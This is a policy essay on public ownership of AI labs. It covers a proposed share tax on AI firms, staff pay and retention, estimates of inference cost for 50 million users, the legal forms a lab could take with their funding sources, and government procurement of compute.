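Senator Sanders's bill would collect the shares as a tax instead of paying for them. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that this is a taking even if Congress calls it a tax. He notes that the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for cable television equipment, and that Sanders openly wants control as well as revenue.

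The bill applies an idea from two other law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They reply that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. Bearer-Friend also denies that the tax would give the government a controlling stake, according to the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*.

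The oyster case is good support for payment in kind, but it doesn't settle much else. Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells, which gave it no say in how anyone ran an oyster business. Half the votes and board seats would bring a state much closer to owning the company, though still short of full control. A lower tax, paid in shares without votes, would be easier to defend in court, but it would give up the control that many supporters of the bill want most.

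### What the money would not buy

A large part of an AI lab's value is in the knowledge of its staff, who can leave, whereas much of General Motors' value was in its factories. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former frontier-lab engineer jhallard points out that California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so researchers can change employers at will. Many of their skills are not written down, such as guessing which settings to use for an expensive training run or working out why a run did worse than expected. Meta hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars each, but had still not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

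jhallard imagines what would happen if the government forced a lab to remove its models' refusals. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave, probably safety researchers first, and the teams they led have to reorganise. Investors take fright, the lab can no longer pay for the computing it has ordered, and the government steps in with guarantees and new rules. It ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

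This is a thought experiment, and events have so far contradicted the part about investors. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, and in May investors valued the company at $965 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, which comes to about $93.5 billion. But Anthropic had refused the government's demand, so its staff had no reason to leave over a change it never made. The scenario may be more accurate for a lab that gives in or one that the government owns.

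Buying the company could even encourage employees to leave. Many own shares, so a purchase at the market price would make them rich just as their employer became a public body. Private buyers usually hold back part of the payment until key people have stayed for a few years. A government could do the same, though it might struggle to justify the payments to voters.

### Paying the staff

Pay for most American civil servants is capped at just under $200,000 a year. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap in total pay (about $400,000), and senior researchers at least five times the cap (about $1 million). It adds that top researchers may own shares in private companies, which makes them harder for the government to employ because of its conflict-of-interest rules.

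A state could afford to match these salaries, and the main obstacles are legal and political. A lab with 500 new PhDs at $400,000 and 500 senior researchers at $1 million would spend $700 million a year on pay, compared with $200 million if everyone earned the civil-service maximum. The extra $500 million is about 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year.

An executive agency has the least freedom to set pay, though special rules let it pay a few senior scientists somewhat more than the usual cap. A government corporation can pay market rates if Congress exempts it, and the Tennessee Valley Authority pays its chief executive on that basis. The exemption should be explicit. Lawyers for the National Veterans Business Development Corporation, a small body Congress created, wrote opinions on whether the federal pay cap and other rules applied to it, and the Justice Department's Office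 of Legal Counsel later had to examine its status.

A contractor that runs a national laboratory sets its own salaries, but the government reimburses each one only up to a limit, which was about $670,000 in 2025. That is more than enough for a new PhD but not for a senior researcher who could earn $1 million elsewhere. Agencies can exempt scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and a public AI lab would be an obvious place to do so.

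A public benefit corporation can pay what it likes and offer shares, but public money tends to bring limits on pay. After the rescues of 2008 and 2009, a Treasury official had to approve the pay of the highest earners at companies such as General Motors and AIG. Senator Sanders's bill would not affect salaries, but it would make paying staff in shares more expensive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would cover new shares issued to employees. To give its staff $1 billion in shares, a company would have to issue $2 billion's worth and give half to the government.

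Schneier and Sanders think a public lab should offer what the civil service offers, plus the chance to develop AI safely in the public interest, rather than compete on pay. Anyone dissatisfied, they say, "can go elsewhere". Lockwood, an engineer who moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, calls it absurd to expect AI staff to work for less because they believe in the mission. He considers the workforce the biggest obstacle to public AI, and he doesn't think higher pay alone would remove it, because people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He found government slow and too tolerant of bad employees.

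Some evidence supports Schneier and Sanders. jhallard recalls that OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a non-profit, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when this looked like a poor financial decision. Many of the most important researchers are already so rich that they care more about interesting work than another million dollars. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for far less than those companies pay.

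But OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, when it was a non-profit, shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, more than $1.9 million. People who join a public lab for its mission may also leave for the same reason if a minister tells them to remove a safeguard. Anthropic is worth $2.2 trillion, so private labs can still afford much higher salaries, though Schneier and Sanders assume that they may not be able to. A public lab on civil-service pay could probably attract enough good people to test models or adapt open ones, but it would be unlikely to keep a team that could lead the field.

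### The cost of answering 50 million people

Inference costs depend mainly on the number of tokens that a model reads and writes. Suppose that 50 million people each make 20 requests a day and that an average answer takes 1,000 tokens, which is roughly 750 words. Then:

50 million people × 20 requests × 1,000 tokens × 365 days = 365 trillion tokens a year

At $1 per million tokens, this costs $365 million a year, or $7.30 a person.

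That price is realistic for an efficient operator with a medium-sized model. A chip that serves many people at once might produce 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. If the chip costs $1.50 an hour, the figure Tan and colleagues used in their plan for an AI Airbus, a million tokens cost about 42 cents. But people ask fewer questions at night, so a service with enough chips for its busiest hours might use only 40% of their capacity on average, which raises the cost to about $1.04. The service would need around 29,000 chips.

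A less efficient operator would pay much more. The Lisbon researchers' chatbot ran on ten chips and took up to 89 seconds to give 500 people replies of 100 tokens each, which is about 560 tokens a second in total. At $1.50 an hour for each chip, that costs around $7 per million tokens. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Lisbon chips were a cheaper type and spent part of the time reading documents. It still shows how much the cost depends on having engineers who know how to run models for many people.

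The table applies a range of prices to the same 365 trillion tokens. The commercial prices are the developers' advertised prices for output at the end of 2025.

| Price per million tokens | Example | Cost per year | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.42 | DeepSeek's main model | $153 million | $3 |
| $1 | An efficient public service | $365 million | $7 |
| $7 | The Lisbon machine, at $1.50 an hour for each chip | $2.6 billion | $51 |
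| $25 | Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model | $9.1 billion | $183 |

These figures exclude the cost of the text a model reads, which developers charge for at a lower rate than the text it writes. The total also depends heavily on how people use the service. Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and agents that carry out long tasks need far more. If just 2% of users also gave the service one programming task a day that used a million tokens, the total would double. A free service would therefore need to limit daily use or charge for heavy use.

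### Why following costs less than leading

These costs don't include developing a new model. Tan and colleagues allow $2 billion for training a leading model, but a developer also has to pay for research. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and experiments.

OpenAI's costs have since grown sharply. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). This year it expects to burn $45 billion beyond what its customers pay, more than 120 times the $365 million in the example.

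A public lab that followed the leaders might spend $365 million on inference, $200 million on 500 staff at $400,000 each, and $100 million on adapting and testing open-weight models. The last two figures are guesses, but even if they are several times too low, the lab would cost a small fraction of what OpenAI spends.

Falling prices widen the difference between a follower's costs and a leader's. As chips and methods improve, a given level of quality costs less, and a follower can keep the savings. If the cost of running a model as good as today's fell by 90% in a year, the same 50 million people could have the same service for $36.5 million. A leader's customers expect a better model next year, so the leader spends its savings on larger experiments and longer answers. It also pays for failed experiments that others can then avoid repeating.

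A lab that follows the leaders still depends on other developers' releases and gives up some of the advantages of being ahead. Leaders learn from their users, and jhallard also points to the revenue that pays for more chips and the better programming models that speed up the lab's engineers. A public lab that fell behind might never catch up. Being behind would hardly matter to someone asking about a pension, but an intelligence agency defending against cyberattacks might need the best model available.

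### Where the money would come from

A lab's legal form determines which sources of money it can use and what happens to it when Congress fails to pass a budget and much of the government shuts down.

| Form | Main sources of money | In a government shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Yearly appropriations, and fees if a law lets it keep them | Must stop most work, unless it protects life or property |
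| Contractor-run national laboratory | Appropriations through the contract, and some paid work | Can continue until money already committed runs out |
| Government corporation | Fees and borrowing, sometimes with appropriations | Can continue on its own income |
| PBC with the state as shareholder | Sales, shares and loans | Can continue, but government customers may pay late |

Yearly appropriations would give Congress the most influence over the lab but make its funding the least certain. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. Government weather forecasters kept working because lives depend on them, but a general chatbot would probably have had to close. Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing, recalls that his employer, a contractor, kept paying him through a similar period until politicians reached an agreement. He says private investors would never accept a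 data centre full of idle chips. Leaving the example's 29,000 chips idle for 43 days would waste about $45 million, at $1.50 per chip per hour. Congress could prevent this by voting the money a year in advance, as it does for veterans' medical care.

User fees avoid shutdowns, and each person would need to pay only a small amount. If all 50 million people paid $1 a month, the lab would collect $600 million a year. But many would use a free private chatbot instead, and the charge would deter some of the people who most needed a public one. The lab could give everyone a free allowance and charge businesses and heavy users, but this would give it an incentive to favor paying customers.

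Borrowing suits buildings and power lines better than chips. A dam can produce electricity for decades, so its owner can repay the debt slowly, but chips may be out of date in five years. At 5% interest, a corporation that borrowed $1 billion would pay about $65 million a year over 30 years, or $231 million a year over five. It should therefore use long-term debt only for things that last, so that its customers don't keep paying for chips it no longer uses.

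A public benefit corporation can also sell shares, which raises money faster than the other forms can. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its flotation and a simultaneous private share sale. That is about 60% of a year's federal research spending. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company whose largest owner wanted it to serve unprofitable users.

An endowment would protect a lab from both shutdowns and investors. If a fund can safely pay out 4% of its value each year, the $365 million service needs an endowment of about $9.1 billion. A lab that spent $45 billion a year would need more than $1.1 trillion, so an endowment is realistic only for a follower. Congress would have to create the fund by law and would lose its yearly chance to object to the lab's spending. The money could come from the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government.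 If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and 4% of that is $2.5 billion a year. The fund would have to sell some shares to pay out that amount, because OpenAI is losing money and cannot be expected to pay dividends.

### Can a government buy computers quickly enough?

Lockwood doubts that a public lab could keep up with industry even if it had the money. He argues that government moves slowly because it works by consensus, and that its large computers are much less reliable than commercial ones. In 2024 he challenged a government laboratory to finish training a trillion-parameter model, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it.

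Past projects partly support his view. In 2015 the Department of Energy ordered a supercomputer called Aurora for delivery in 2018. Intel, the main supplier, cancelled the chip at the centre of the design, and the redesigned machine opened fully to researchers only in January 2025. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months. These are extreme cases. Aurora was a new design, while xAI bought chips that Nvidia was already selling, which a public lab could also do.

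A state could also rent computers, or share them with a company. Lockwood favours partnerships and thinks critics of private contractors ignore how well those contractors have served the national laboratories. In October 2025 the Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD announced a computer called Lux, which they planned to have running in about six months. Companies would provide equipment and capital, the department would host the machine, and both sides would use it. The state gets computers sooner this way but has to share them.

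Switzerland has partly met Lockwood's challenge. It trained Apertus entirely on Alps, a public supercomputer that was among the ten fastest in the world, but even the larger version of Apertus has only about a fourteenth of the parameters he asked for.

A public lab that follows the leading labs can order chips as its number of users grows and doesn't have to match anyone else's pace. If it wanted to lead, it would have to order chips years ahead, before it knew what it would need. Ordering that early is easier for a government corporation than for an agency.
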